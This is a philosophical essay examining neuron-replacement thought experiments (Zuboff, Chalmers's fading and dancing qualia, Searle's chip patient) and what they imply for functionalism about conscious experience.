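Zuboff needs to explain how something as distant as the speech centre could help determine how a lamp looks. He begins with the Necker cube, a line drawing of a transparent cube that people can see in two ways. The lower square can look like the front of the cube, as if we were looking down at it, or like the back, as if we were looking up. With practice, we can switch between the two at will.

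When the cube seems to switch, nothing on the paper changes, so the difference must be in us. Zuboff suggests that it lies in how we are ready to respond. Someone who sees the lower square as the front is ready to point to it if asked for the front, to imagine a cup standing on one surface rather than another, and to expect the cube to feel a certain way. When the look changes, all of this changes together. Zuboff claims that the new look simply is the new pattern of readiness, and that it would be contradictory to see the cube one way while being ready in every respect to treat it the other way.

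He contrasts this with a view he calls "intrinsicism", on which the intrinsic character of processing in the visual cortex alone determines how a thing looks. Intrinsicism seems natural because the look appears to come first and cause the response. Zuboff answers that the drawing's orientation also seemed to be on the paper, causing us to see it, when it depended on how we saw it. He thinks we make the same mistake when we suppose that the visual cortex has determined the look before the rest of the brain responds.

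Zuboff compares activity in the visual cortex to a pawn in chess. The pawn is a piece of wood or stone, but it is a pawn only because of its role in the game. Similarly, the firing of certain cells in the visual cortex *is* the seeing of a line at a certain angle, but only because of its effects on speech, thought and action. So this doesn't mean that seeing takes place in the speech centre. If we cut the cells off from everything they affect, they might still fire, but nobody would see anything by means of them. And if we replace the wooden pawn with a button that moves the same way, the game continues with the same number of pawns.

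Colour is harder for this account because, although we respond differently to the two orientations of the cube, it's less obvious what responses would distinguish the look of red from the look of blue if the two had always been swapped. Zuboff thinks that each colour has its own set of relations to all the others. Blue and yellow blend into green, and he thinks that if red took the place of green, the blend would look wrong even to someone who had experienced it that way from birth. He compares these relations to nine having three as its square root, which is a necessary fact about nine, unlike its being the number of planets (as people then counted them).

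Zuboff once saw a pink spot on his brown briefcase and thought someone had splashed bleach on it. Then he realised that a narrow beam of sunlight was coming through a gap in the curtain, and the spot now looked like brightly lit brown. He found he could switch between the two appearances, as he could with the cube. According to Zuboff, the change was in his readiness to respond to how the colour would blend and contrast with others, in the sun and out of it.

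These examples show that looks and responses change together. An intrinsicist expects this too, since a change in the visual cortex could alter the look and so the responses. Zuboff himself allows that such a change may cause the new responses. We therefore can't tell from these examples whether the responses constitute the look or merely follow from it. In the case of colour, Zuboff says that something like his account must be true because the replacement argument has established functionalism, and he doesn't rely on the account being persuasive on its own. The account therefore can't also be used to support step 3 of that argument.

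If the account is right, the patient's vision depends on how the device affects the speech unit S and the movement unit M. Both are in the same states as they would be if living tissue were in V's place, so her vision is unchanged. Base 2 gives the same result, because it makes her experience depend only on the material and states of the remaining biological part. A defender who says that she has lost her sight therefore has to include the visual unit itself in the base, as base 3 does.

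### Whether experience has to make a difference

Epiphenomenalists hold that the brain produces experience but that experience has no effects on the brain. They can reject step 3 immediately. If seeing red never causes anyone to say "red", there is no reason to expect the patient to say something else when she stops seeing red. Zuboff's argument therefore seems to beg the question against epiphenomenalists.

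He replies that we talk about our qualia, so they should be able to affect the speech centre. He adds that intrinsicists who identify qualia with physical properties of the tissue face the same problem as epiphenomenalists. Those properties affect speech only through signals that something else could send, so he concludes that they make no more difference to what anyone says than an epiphenomenon would.

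The last step of this reply doesn't follow, for a reason Block gives in his criticism of Shoemaker. He compares two computers that do the same thing, one hydraulic and one electrical. The electrical computer works without fluid, but the fluid in the hydraulic computer still affects how that computer works, since it stops if the fluid is drained. Block thinks the felt quality of pain could be like the fluid. It might be crucial to producing the effects of pain in us, even if a different kind of being had "ersatz pain", a state that feels like nothing and produces the same effects in another way.

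He distinguishes two claims that are easy to confuse:

- A pain could lose its felt quality and still have all the same effects.
- There could be some other state that has no felt quality and has all the same effects as a pain.

An epiphenomenalist must accept the first claim, but someone who believes that absent qualia are possible needs only the second. In Block's example of a being with ersatz pain, a small man inside its head looks up every response in an enormous table and presses the buttons that move its body. Block uses the example to show that a person can consistently believe both that absent qualia are possible and that real pain works through the way it feels. He does not offer it as proof that absent qualia are possible.

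The same reasoning applies to the device. Perhaps the look of the red lamp, as the tissue in V produced it, caused the patient to say "red". V* now causes her to say "red" electrically, without any look. Her experience used to affect what she said, but we should not expect its absence to change what she says now that V* has the same effect. Bypassing part of a hydraulic computer with an electrical circuit doesn't change the results on the screen either. A defender of the remainder position can therefore reject step 3 without becoming an epiphenomenalist.

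*Hidden Qualia* challenges step 3 from another direction. It argues that there could be qualia we cannot tell we are having, and that finding some qualia by introspection does not show that all qualia can be found that way. If this is right, one cannot assume in general that every change in experience could show. But its cases are not very close to the patient's. They involve having an experience without noticing it, whereas according to the remainder position, she lacks an experience she believes she has.

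The word "think" in step 2 is also ambiguous. The device guarantees that the rest of her brain will be in the same states, but this guarantees that her thoughts will be the same only if they depend on those states alone. Chalmers distinguishes judgements, in a thin sense that means little more than dispositions to report something, from beliefs about one's own experience, which the experience itself may partly constitute. When the patient attended to the red lamp before the operation and thought "it looks like *that*", the look of red may have been part of her thought. If it was, and the look has gone, that belief has changed, even though she is disposed to say all the same things. Zuboff would then be justified in saying that her judgements in the thin sense are the same, but he could not assume that all her beliefs are the same without first assuming that her experience is.

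This shows that the patient's brain could produce the right words without sight, and that this is consistent with both the stipulation about the device and the idea that experience normally affects behaviour. It gives us no reason to think that she has lost her sight. If she had, she would still be wrong about the two lamps, and the objections to step 3 do little to make that easier to believe.

### A contradiction or a very implausible story

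Zuboff claims that function determines experience as a matter of logic. He supports this by saying that it is a contradiction for someone to move about on the basis of sight when they do not see. That is true if "sight" means visual experience, since nobody can act on the basis of an experience they don't have. But someone who thinks the patient may not see can say instead that signals from the device guide her hand as her sight used to. This description contains no obvious contradiction.

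Chalmers gives two reasons why his own replacement arguments, which work by degrees, cannot establish a logical impossibility:

1. The cases in which experience changes without the person noticing seem intelligible, however implausible they are.
2. The arguments start from the fact that a particular person or brain is conscious, which we know from experience and not by logic. Even if unnoticed changes were logically impossible, it would follow only that *if* one system with a certain organisation has an experience, every other system with that organisation has it too. It would not follow that the organisation had to produce experience in the first place.

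The second reason is a problem for functionalism as a theory of what experience is, but it does not help the remainder position. The patient saw normally before her operation, so the conditional would settle her case. The first reason does help, because if we can make sense of a patient who is blind on one side without knowing it, Zuboff needs more than the strangeness of her situation to show that it is logically impossible.

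Zuboff sometimes states his conclusion less strongly. After considering how odd it is to suppose that a set of responses could capture the look of red, he calls functionalism "by far the lesser of two apparent absurdities". This judgement about which of two views is harder to believe seems reasonable, and it supports the claim that in our world a functional replacement for the visual cortex would very probably preserve sight.

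### Beyond the visual cortex

Zuboff says the closest thing he knows to his argument is the discussion of replacing a pain centre in *Thought* (1973) by Gilbert Harman, one of his supervisors when he was a graduate student. In his own discussion of pain, Zuboff asks us to imagine having a pain in the right hand while being set to respond to it in every way as if it were a tickle on the sole of the left foot. He cannot see how it could still be a pain in the hand.

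His reasoning about the visual cortex also applies to pain. If a device replaced whatever tissue produces the patient's pain and her hand were then burned, she would pull it away, beg for something to stop the pain, and dread it happening again. A defender of the remainder position who thinks that this tissue contributes the felt quality would have to say that her hand doesn't hurt. Many people find this harder to accept than a mistake about a lamp, though Block's reply can be made here too, and ersatz pain is his own example.

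Zuboff at first suggests that the argument covers the whole brain. If replacing one part leaves experience unchanged, so should replacing a second, and so on until no tissue is left. He then qualifies this, because the visual cortex matters to the mind through what it supplies to speech, movement, memory and thought, while other parts of the brain carry out those functions themselves. A large device that replaced several of those parts might keep their combined effect on the body while merging the functions or doing without them. The patient would behave the same, but by Zuboff's own standard some of her mind might be gone. To avoid this, he imagines replacing single neurons, each with its own tiny device, so that no replacement is large enough to span two functions.

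## Replacing the brain one neuron at a time

Several philosophers described operations like this in the 1980s while arguing about Searle's claim that running the right program is not enough for a mind. Pylyshyn (1980), in *The 'causal power' of machines*, asked what would happen if artificial components gradually replaced those of a brain, each doing the same job as the original. Steven Savitt discussed a similar case in *Searle's Demon and the Brain Simulator Reply*.

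Cuda directed his version at people who, like Searle, think the mind is physical but reject functionalism because it attributes conscious states to things that supposedly have none, such as a brain simulator made of water pipes. His story replaces neurons with homunculi, tiny people who know a great deal about neurophysiology. Each has a device that can read and change a neuron's state. A man named Fred agrees to a series of operations. In the first, surgeons remove one neuron, A, and a homunculus takes over its job.

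If the surgeons carry on, Fred ends up with a head full of homunculi and no neurons. The homunculi are organised in the same way his brain was, so a functionalist will say that he is still conscious. Cuda's opponents have to deny this, and then they have to explain when Fred stopped being conscious. They can't point to a change in what his remaining neurons were doing, because those neurons were always in the states they would have been in without the operations.

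### From Dave to Robot

Chalmers uses silicon chips instead of homunculi. His series begins with an ordinary person, whom Mogensen calls Dave, and ends with Robot, a functional duplicate of Dave with chips in place of neurons. To test the claim that material matters to consciousness, Chalmers supposes that Robot has no experience because it is made of silicon.

In the first case after Dave, a chip replaces one neuron. The surrounding neurons communicate electrically and chemically, so the chip needs transducers to turn their signals into digital ones. It computes a response, and effectors turn the result into the electrical and chemical signals that the old neuron would have sent. In the next case, chips replace two neighbouring neurons. These chips can exchange digital signals directly, so the engineer removes the transducers and effectors between them and wires them together.

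As the patches of silicon grow, biochemistry remains only around their edges. By the end, biochemistry plays no essential part in the system, though transducers and effectors still connect Robot to a body. If glial cells, the other main kind of brain cell, contribute to the organisation, chips replace them too.

Removing the transducers between neighbouring chips matters if Block is right that electrochemical signalling could be what makes a brain conscious. A lone chip still exchanges chemical signals with all its neighbours, and a connection becomes purely digital only when there is a chip at both ends. If the surgeon chooses neurons at random, only about 1% of the connections run between two chips when 10% of the neurons have been replaced, and about a quarter do at 50%. If the surgeon replaces one region at a time, that region loses its electrochemical signalling much sooner. So even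 if experience declines during the series, it need not decline in proportion to the number of neurons replaced.

Since Dave is conscious and Robot by assumption is not, Chalmers thinks that one of two things must happen between them:

- **Fading qualia.** Experience weakens step by step until there is none left.
- **Suddenly disappearing qualia.** Rich experience vanishes at one small replacement step.

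*Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) lists the same two outcomes and the functionalist's answer that consciousness persists throughout. It attributes the first outcome to Tononi and his fellow neuroscientist Christof Koch, based on their argument about digital simulations of brains. To test their view, it describes a thought experiment in which tiny robots connect a man's remaining neurons to a growing software simulation of the rest. The man advocates integrated information theory, and he insists that he is conscious even though the theory implies that his consciousness is fading.

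Chalmers argues that both fading and sudden disappearance are so implausible that we should give up the assumption that led to them. If experience neither fades nor suddenly disappears, Robot is conscious.

### Joe at the basketball game

Suppose Dave is watching a basketball game. The players wear bright red and yellow, the fans are shouting, and Dave has a throbbing headache. Joe, a system about halfway between Dave and Robot, is in the same situation. If qualia fade, Joe sees pale pink where Dave sees bright red, hears a distant rumble where Dave hears a roar, and feels his headache as only a mild twinge. Some shades that look different to Dave look the same to Joe.

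Chalmers doesn't insist on these details, since experience might fade in ways we can't imagine. But he thinks brightness and subtle distinctions would have to go before experience disappeared altogether. If they all vanished together at the last moment, that would be another case of suddenly disappearing qualia.

Joe is a functional duplicate of Dave, so he exclaims about the bright red uniforms and complains about the noise, both sincerely. If someone handed him the players' shirts, he would sort them by shade exactly as Dave would, including shirts that look identical to him. If judging something just means being in a state with a certain functional role, Joe judges that he sees bright red.

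The principle that Joe would break is roughly this:

> A conscious being can form generally accurate judgements about its own experience if it is rational, attentive and cognitively unimpaired, and has the necessary concepts.

Chalmers presents this as an empirical generalisation that allows for small mistakes. But Joe is wrong about almost everything he is experiencing, and he could not correct his mistakes by attending more carefully.

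The principle doesn't apply to Robot, which by assumption isn't conscious. It also allows for patients who deny that they are blind, because Chalmers thinks their reasoning is impaired. Ordinary cases of faded experience don't conflict with the principle either. When Dave falls asleep, his experience fades, but so does his ability to report and respond to things, and he doesn't believe he is wide awake. A dog's colour experience is less rich than ours, but dogs are also worse at telling colours apart. Joe's case is different because his experience fades while everything else keeps working as before.

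Joe would be less badly mistaken if, as Searle supposes, he knew what was happening but couldn't say so. Chalmers replies that nothing in Joe's brain could correspond to such knowledge.

Mogensen reports a different objection from Block, who argues that Joe's cognitive mechanisms are impaired because the processes Joe uses for introspection are misfiring. Chalmers says that they work as well as Dave's, since the two are functional duplicates. But this assumes that a mechanism can be impaired only if its functional organisation is abnormal, which an opponent of Chalmers need not accept. Mogensen thinks that Block has found a real weakness, but adds that something bizarre is obviously going on in Joe's case and that someone may yet repair Chalmers's argument.

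The evidence for the principle is also limited, because we have observed rational people only with ordinary brains, in which the usual functions always go with the usual tissue. Biological theorists expect those people to describe their experience correctly too. Our observations do not directly show whether judgements would still match experience if someone replaced the tissue and kept the functions, so Chalmers has to extend the principle to a new kind of case. He can reasonably say that this is the simplest extension, since otherwise our knowledge of our own experience would depend on a material that makes no difference to how we arrive at that knowledge. This counts in his favour, but less than the long record of accurate introspection might suggest.

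A defender of the remainder position would more naturally expect Joe to lose some of his experiences than to have them all dim. Suppose the surgeon replaces all the neurons that encode visual information before touching any others. One might then expect Joe to hear the crowd as loudly as Dave does but have no visual experience. This would be partial consciousness, in which a subject keeps some of the original experiences undimmed and lacks the others. Mogensen points out that Chalmers's argument would still apply. Joe would now be wrong about whether he sees the uniforms, rather than about how bright they look.

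### The comparison with a heap of sand

Some critics think that arguments about replacing a brain neuron by neuron rely on the same faulty reasoning as the sorites paradox. A million grains of sand make a heap, and taking one grain from a heap still leaves a heap. If we apply the second claim often enough, we seem to prove that a single grain is a heap.

Some versions of the argument do have that form, including one that *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) presents as a challenge to non-physicalist theories of mind. In this version, replacing one neuron is a negligible change, so the person's consciousness stays the same. Surgeons repeat the step until no neurons remain, so the silicon brain must be conscious. A critic can object that many negligible changes may add up to a large one, as they do with the sand.

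Chalmers allows that there could be a continuum between full experience and none, which the heap argument ignores. He does not rely on the claim that one replacement can never make a difference. Instead, he argues that the cases in the middle are very unlikely because they would contain people like Joe. There is no comparable objection to a medium-sized pile of sand, so we can easily accept that a pile gradually becomes less heap-like.

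Mogensen agrees that Chalmers does not use the heap argument's premise, but thinks vagueness can still help Chalmers's opponents if they treat consciousness as a pattern across the whole brain.

Chalmers also considers replacing neurons with homunculi instead of silicon, as Cuda did. He then reduces the number of homunculi, with each one looking after more components and keeping written records of them, until a single homunculus does all the work by updating marks on paper. Chalmers accepts that if the causal organisation among the marks is the same as in the original brain, the whole system has experiences, though the homunculus itself need not share them. Many people find this incredible and could take it as a reason to doubt his principle about introspection. He replies to similar doubts that it is just as surprising that a hundred billion neurons produce experience, and yet they do.

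### Whether experience could vanish at one step

The principle about introspection doesn't rule out suddenly disappearing qualia. If Dave's experience stayed rich until the surgeon replaced one particular neuron and then vanished, nobody in the series would be both conscious and badly mistaken about their own experience, so Chalmers needs different objections to this possibility.

Chalmers thinks any cut-off point would be arbitrary. If experience vanished when half the neurons had been replaced, we could ask why it didn't vanish at a quarter. A surgeon could even replace the critical neuron in smaller pieces, and then swapping a few molecules would take someone from experiencing a basketball game to experiencing nothing. Chalmers also argues that such a sudden disappearance would require a brute discontinuity in the laws of nature. In all the fundamental laws we know, he says, one magnitude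 depends continuously on another, and combining continuous dependencies never produces a discontinuous one.

He adds that the surgeon could swap the critical neuron and its chip back and forth, making a whole field of experience repeatedly disappear and return. This is less of a problem than it sounds. Mogensen notes that some scientists take seriously the idea that ordinary consciousness consists of separate frames with gaps between them. If it does, we would not expect to notice the gaps, because we would not be conscious during them.

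In *Yet Another Objection to Fading and Dancing Qualia*, Aides offers two counterexamples to the claim about discontinuity. In the photoelectric effect, light knocks electrons out of a metal only if its frequency is above a threshold. Frequency varies continuously, but an electron either leaves the metal or stays in it. His other example is a vase hanging from a rope. If someone cuts the rope one fibre at a time, the rope eventually fails and the vase smashes on the floor.

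Chalmers can accept both examples without accepting that rich experience could give way to nothing with no intermediate stage. Just above the threshold frequency, an electron leaves the metal with almost no energy to spare, and its energy then increases smoothly with the frequency. A similar law for consciousness would allow very faint experience close to the threshold, so experience could still fade. The vase passes through every height on its way down, and its fall results from many gradual changes in the forces on the rope.

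Aides has a better objection. Chalmers holds that nobody could predict the existence of conscious experience from physics alone. He thinks the laws that connect brains with experience are additional laws of nature, so it is unclear how much we can infer about their form from the known laws of physics. The continuity of physics may be some reason to expect these laws to be continuous too, but not a very strong one.

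### A model of sudden collapse

Sebastián and Martínez (2024) argue in *Gradualism, bifurcation and fading qualia* that experience could collapse abruptly even if the underlying laws are continuous. They think philosophers often assume that only an abrupt low-level change can produce an abrupt higher-level one. This is true of how a continuous system changes from one instant to the next. But such a system may spend nearly all its time close to a stable state, and a tiny low-level change can remove that state.

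They illustrate this with an equation for a person's experience:

dH/dt = LH + H³ − H⁵

*H* is the vividness of the experience, and dH/dt is how fast the vividness changes. *L* corresponds to the number of active neurons, but it can be negative, so we can read it only as a quantity that falls as the surgeon replaces neurons, not as a count.

Vividness stays constant when dH/dt is zero. This happens when H = 0, and also when L + H² − H⁴ = 0. The second condition is a quadratic equation in H², with the solutions

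H² = (1 ± √(1 + 4L)) / 2

The plus sign gives a stable state and the minus sign an unstable one. For example, when L = −0.2, *H* is about 0.85 in the stable state and 0.53 in the unstable one. If *H* starts at 0.9 or 0.8, it moves towards 0.85. But if it starts at 0.5, just under the unstable value, it falls to 0.

| *L* | Stable vivid value of *H* | Unstable value of *H* above 0 | Is *H* = 0 stable? |
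|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.10 | None | No |
| 0 | 1.00 | None | No |
| −0.10 | 0.94 | 0.34 | Yes |
| −0.20 | 0.85 | 0.53 | Yes |
| −0.24 | 0.77 | 0.63 | Yes |
| −0.26 | None | None | Yes |

The two non-zero values move closer together as *L* falls and meet at *L* = −0.25, where *H* is about 0.71. Below that, 1 + 4*L* is negative and has no real square root, so the vivid state no longer exists and *H* must fall to 0. Replacing one more neuron can therefore end the person's experience, even though every term in the equation is continuous.

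Mogensen objects that Sebastián and Martínez give no positive reason to think an equation like this governs experience. They say only that we shouldn't assume otherwise. He also points out that *H* still passes through every value between 0.71 and 0 as it falls. Chalmers had anticipated this kind of model. He noted that in nonlinear systems a small change in one quantity can produce a large change in another, but that there are still intermediate values, so the comparison still implies fading qualia.

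Sebastián and Martínez can reply that the intermediate values don't last. If the fall is quick, no one spends a whole basketball game in Joe's condition. At most, someone briefly fails to realise that his experience is fading, which seems much easier to accept. But Mogensen observes that the equation doesn't specify whether a unit of time is a millisecond or a year, so we can't tell from it whether the fall is quick in any ordinary sense. The fall also begins slowly. If *L* is −0.26 and *H* is 0.71, vividness decreases by only about 0.007 per unit of time, and this stage gets slower the closer *L* is to the critical value. Replacing a single neuron would push *L* only very slightly past that value.

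Experience also fades somewhat before the collapse. As *L* goes from 0 to −0.25, the stable value of *H* drops from 1.00 to 0.71. A person at that point would have lost more than a quarter of the vividness of his experience but would still say that everything looked as bright as ever, and he could remain in that state indefinitely. A different equation might keep vividness almost constant until the collapse, but then we would want to know why experience should obey it.

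The model also has the odd consequence that two men with the same organisation and the same material in every part could differ in experience. When *L* is −0.1, vividness is stable at both 0.94 and 0. A man who reached this point by losing neurons would still have vivid experience. If another man had gone past −0.25, lost all experience, and then had neurons put back until *L* was −0.1 again, his vividness would stay at 0. Unless some further physical difference fixed the value of *H*, their experience would depend partly on their histories and would not supervene even on base 3.

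Even if the model is right, it doesn't directly support the remainder position. In the model, a person keeps almost all of his experience while chips replace many of his neurons, then loses all of it, including the experience that his remaining tissue used to support. For the tissue to stay conscious on its own, *H* would have to measure the vividness of only one kind of experience. Vision might then collapse at one step while hearing continued. The person could hear someone ask whether he sees anything, and he would wrongly say yes, which is the kind of mistake about his own experience that sudden disappearance was supposed to avoid.

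### Dancing qualia

Even if the argument about Joe succeeds, it shows only that functional duplicates of conscious beings have some experience. Perhaps Robot sees blue where Dave sees red. The cases between them might then see intermediate colours, or colours unknown to us, and this would not make them wrong about how bright their experiences are or which shades differ. To rule out such inversions, Chalmers (1996), in *The Conscious Mind*, uses a second argument, which he had also published a year earlier. It works as follows:

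1. Suppose that Dave sees red and his silicon duplicate sees blue. Mark the points in the series at which chips have replaced 10% of the brain, 20%, and so on.
2. There are ten jumps between the two ends. Some differences in colour are too small to notice, as when the shade of a painted wall changes very gradually. But ten unnoticeable differences are not enough to get from red to blue. At least one of the jumps must therefore involve a difference that a person would notice if he had both experiences.
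3. Take the two systems on either side of that jump. They differ only in that a small region contains neurons in one and silicon in the other. Suppose for simplicity that the first system is Dave and that the second, whom Chalmers calls Bill, sees blue.
4. Build a silicon circuit like Bill's and install it in Dave's head as a backup. It receives the same inputs as Dave's own circuit, so its state keeps up, but it doesn't yet affect the rest of his brain.
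5. Add a switch that determines which of the two circuits affects the rest of the brain.

While the neural circuit is in control, Dave looks at an apple and sees red. The silicon backup makes no difference to him. When someone flips the switch, the silicon takes over and Dave becomes just like Bill, apart from an idle piece of tissue, so the apple should now look blue to him. If the switch goes back and forth, his experience should alternate between red and blue.

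But Dave doesn't notice anything, because the circuits have the same effects on the rest of his brain. He doesn't even lose his train of thought. Chalmers thinks this is extremely implausible, because a rational person who is paying attention should be able to notice a significant change in his experience. The argument also works against absent qualia, because it only requires two neighbouring systems, one with vivid experience and the other with much fainter experience.

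Aides thinks Dave might notice the switching after all. If the brain is partly random, the two circuits could drift into different states even though each is working normally. Alternating between them might then produce a sequence of signals that neither would produce alone, just as a video may flicker if it keeps switching between two slightly different versions. Aides is right about the switch as Chalmers describes it. But two living circuits would produce the same effect, so Dave would be noticing a mismatch in the signals, not the difference between tissue and silicon. An engineer could prevent the mismatch by copying the active circuit's state to the other just before each switch.

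Chalmers acknowledges that the argument does not rule out every kind of inversion. Nobody would notice a switch between two nearly identical shades of dark red, whichever view of consciousness is right. Replacing half the brain at once would not solve this problem, because we might then suspect that the switch creates a new person, who has no earlier experience to compare with the present one. Chalmers thinks it helps that colour experience probably depends on a small area of the brain, so replacing one small circuit could change the experience from red to blue. The argument also leaves open whether qualia depend on a system's speed or its past, but he sees little reason to believe they depend on either.

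Chalmers also worries that if qualia depend on molecular details, they might be changing right now without our noticing, since the molecules in our neurons change all the time while the neurons go on doing the same job. A biological theorist who thinks that electrochemical signalling matters can reply that exchanging one molecule for another of the same kind preserves this signalling, while replacing the neuron with a chip removes it. Experience could therefore depend on the signalling rather than on function, though we would still need a reason to think that it does.

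### Memory and comparison

A more serious objection is that Dave would report no change whether or not the apple looked different to him. To notice a change, he has to remember how the apple looked a moment ago and compare that with how it looks now. The parts of his brain that do this receive the same signals from both circuits, so they are in the same states as they would be if nobody had touched the switch, and Dave reports that the colour is the same.

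Dave's memory of the colour may also change, as in the sudden colour change that Shoemaker discussed. This would happen if he remembers a colour with the same circuit he uses to see it. There would then be no conflict between his memory and his present experience for him to notice.

Chalmers could remove the need for memory by using a switch that affects only the right half of the visual field. With two red apples in front of him, Dave would then be in much the same position as the patient with the two lamps. He would have a red experience and a blue experience at once and be unable to tell them apart, and a faulty memory would not explain that.

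Chalmers suggests that someone could in principle carry out the experiment on him. He predicts that he would report a constant shade of red and become even more convinced that function determines qualia. But the way the circuits work guarantees that he would report this whether or not his qualia switched back and forth, so his opponents would predict the same report. The experiment would confirm that the engineer had built the circuit properly, but it would not help determine what Chalmers had experienced.

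In his book, Chalmers called dancing qualia the more convincing of his two arguments against absent qualia. He thought an opponent might accept fading, but would find it much harder to accept that someone could miss a striking change while looking straight at it. According to Mogensen, Chalmers now considers the fading argument stronger. The problem with memory is one reason to agree with him. Joe doesn't have to remember how the uniforms used to look to be wrong about how they look now, because they look pale pink to him and he sincerely says they look bright red.

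## Whether the remaining tissue could know of the loss but be unable to say so

If Joe could tell that the uniforms' colours had faded and was only unable to say so, he would not be wrong about them. Searle's *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992) describes such a case. A patient is slowly going blind because her brain is deteriorating, and her doctors put silicon chips into her visual cortex. As they add more chips, she finds that the area of her experience is shrinking. The doctors hold up a red object and ask what she sees. She wants to cry out that she is going totally blind, but she hears her own voice, which she no longer controls, say that there is a red object in front of her.

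The story should appeal to a defender of the remainder position. The patient has lost her sight but still hears the doctors normally, so she is partially conscious. She knows what has happened to her but can't tell anyone, so nobody has to believe that a rational woman could be blind and think that she sees.

Searle presents this as one of three possible outcomes:

- **Experience preserved.** The chips restore her vision. The doctors eventually replace her whole brain, and her thoughts, memories and experiences continue as before.
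- **Experience shrinking.** Her experience dwindles to nothing while her behaviour stays the same.
- **Paralysis.** Her mental life is unchanged, but she gradually becomes unable to move. She hears the doctors call her brain dead and suggest unplugging her, and she can't object.

He thinks we cannot exclude any of these by reasoning alone. But he considers it empirically absurd to suppose that silicon could duplicate all the causal powers of neurons, so he doesn't expect her experience to be preserved.

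Paralysis is irrelevant to the dispute about functional replacements. Chalmers points out that his principle applies only to systems that keep the original organisation, and a patient paralysed by her chips has not kept it. In the three-part brain, a red lamp makes the movement unit M pull a lever. If the hand stays still, either V* has sent the wrong signal or the surgeon has damaged something else.

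Paralysis does matter to Searle's own argument, which is about behaviour. People with Guillain–Barré syndrome can be completely paralysed and fully conscious, so consciousness does not require movement. Searle concludes that consciousness and behaviour are independent. He also says that functional role and causal relations are irrelevant to whether conscious states exist, but his three outcomes do not support this stronger claim. In them, he compares experience only with what an observer could see from outside, while functionalists also care about the internal processes that link visual input to speech.

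### Where the new belief could be

In Searle's story, the patient comes to believe "I can't see anything", is amazed, and wants to cry out. Chalmers replies that if the chips are functional replacements, nothing in her brain could produce these new mental states. Her remaining neurons are doing what they would do if she still saw normally, and in that case they would support the belief that she sees a red object. The chips can't produce the new belief either, since silicon is supposed to contribute nothing to her mental life in this story. The only remaining source would be a special interaction between neurons and silicon that makes no difference to how either of them works.

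We can check this reply by asking what belief supervenes on. Suppose the patient is looking at a red lamp with V in place and believes she sees it. The surgeon then swaps V for V*. The table shows what each of the three candidate bases implies about her belief.

| What belief supervenes on | Does the swap change this base? | What she believes after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Base 1: the functional organisation of the whole | No | "I see a red lamp" |
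| Base 2: the material and states of the biological remainder alone | No | "I see a red lamp" |
| Base 3: the functional organisation together with what every part is made of | Yes, because V* is not living tissue | Perhaps "I see a red lamp", perhaps "I am blind" |

On base 1, her belief stays the same because V* takes V's place in the same pattern of causes and effects, and all the parts are in corresponding states.

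Base 2 lets us say that only living tissue has beliefs, but this does not seem to help Searle. The living tissue consists of the speech unit S and the movement unit M. The surgeon has not altered what they are made of, and V* puts them into the same states that V would have. If their material and states were enough before the operation for her to believe that she saw the lamp, they are enough now.

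Only base 3 allows her belief to change. It doesn't require a change, because the base can differ while what supervenes on it stays the same. Searle therefore also needs a law under which she believes she is blind when silicon is in V's place.

Such a belief would be very unlike the beliefs we know. When someone realises that she is going blind, her heart beats faster, she stops following the conversation, and she remembers the moment for years. None of this can happen to the patient. Her brain sends the same signals to her heart as it would if she were calmly looking at a lamp, and it stores the same memories. If she is still horrified the next day, her horror can't depend on anything stored in her brain, because her brain has stored the memories of an ordinary afternoon. If she concludes from "I can't see" that she ought to tell the doctors, no process in her brain leads from the first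 thought to the second. Searle therefore needs a whole train of thought, rather than a single belief, that runs alongside her brain activity without affecting it.

Chalmers finds a change this large much harder to accept than a change in a few colours. He says a switch from neurons to silicon might conceivably turn some red experiences blue, but here it would turn "Nice basketball game" into the thought that one is trapped in a horror film. If beliefs depended on physical facts in this way, the rules would be arbitrary, because the same organisation would produce delight when made of neurons and dismay when made of silicon.

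Searle's story does make sense if we change the operation. Suppose that disease destroys V and nobody replaces it. S receives the signal 0, as it would in the dark, and prepares the output "dark". The surgeon then disconnects S from the mouth and installs a separate device that computes what a sighted woman would say and produces that speech. The patient can know that she is blind, try to say so, and hear a voice that she doesn't control. Her belief that she is blind is located where such beliefs usually are in her brain, and visitors notice nothing odd.

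Parts of Searle's text suggest a case like this one. He supposes that the brain regions responsible for consciousness may themselves be deteriorating, while the chips duplicate the input-output functions of the whole central nervous system. But then the chips preserve only the woman's outward behaviour, and the remaining tissue is no longer in the states it would otherwise have been in. A functionalist can accept that she is blind and knows it, because her functional organisation has changed.

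Searle asks us to imagine the operation from the patient's point of view, and he is right that this is easy. But when we imagine going blind, we normally imagine noticing it, and a functional replacement leaves noticing unchanged. We are probably imagining the operation with the separate speaking device instead.

### Who could accept a belief without a trace

Philosophers already accept that two people can have different beliefs even when their brains are going through the same processes. The usual example is Putnam's XYZ, a liquid that looks and behaves like water but isn't H₂O. A man who grew up around XYZ and calls it "water" has beliefs about XYZ, while a man here with the same brain processes has beliefs about H₂O. The patient's beliefs about her own experience may have changed in a similar way, if the look of the lamp was once part of her thought about it and is now gone.

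This is a reasonable way to reject Chalmers's reply for some beliefs, but it doesn't support Searle's conclusion. The two men differ in what their thoughts are about, but neither is surprised, and neither has a thought that the other would express in different words. Likewise, the patient may have lost a belief about how the lamp looks to her, but that doesn't give her the belief that she is blind or a wish to tell the doctors.

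A substance dualist, who thinks the mind is a non-physical thing distinct from the brain, can attribute the new belief to the patient's soul. The soul might depend on living tissue for its visual experience, receive none from the device, and realise this. But substance dualists usually hold that the soul acts on the body. If it does, her wish to cry out should have its normal effect on S, which is living tissue the surgeon has not touched, and she should announce that she is blind. In that case V used to affect S both directly through its signal and indirectly through the soul, and V* reproduces only the direct effect. V* is therefore not a functional replacement, and the case is again Zuboff's "A Change Expressed". To keep Searle's ending, the dualist has to say that the soul lost its influence over healthy tissue at exactly the moment when it had a loss to report.

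A dualist who denies that the mind ever acts on the body does not have this problem, because on that view wishes never cause speech. But such a dualist still has to explain why our words usually match our thoughts, and can do so only with laws under which the brain produces thoughts that fit the words it is about to produce. Searle's ending requires those laws to stop working when part of the brain is silicon. This is consistent, but it's hard to see a reason to believe it.

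In 1974, before Searle, the British philosopher Robert Kirk told a similar story about a man who loses his senses one by one. Kirk then opposed physicalism, the view that everything is physical. As Sepetyi (2021) recounts, Kirk argued that year that zombies are logically possible and that consciousness must therefore be something more than physical. He later changed his mind and argued that zombies are impossible.

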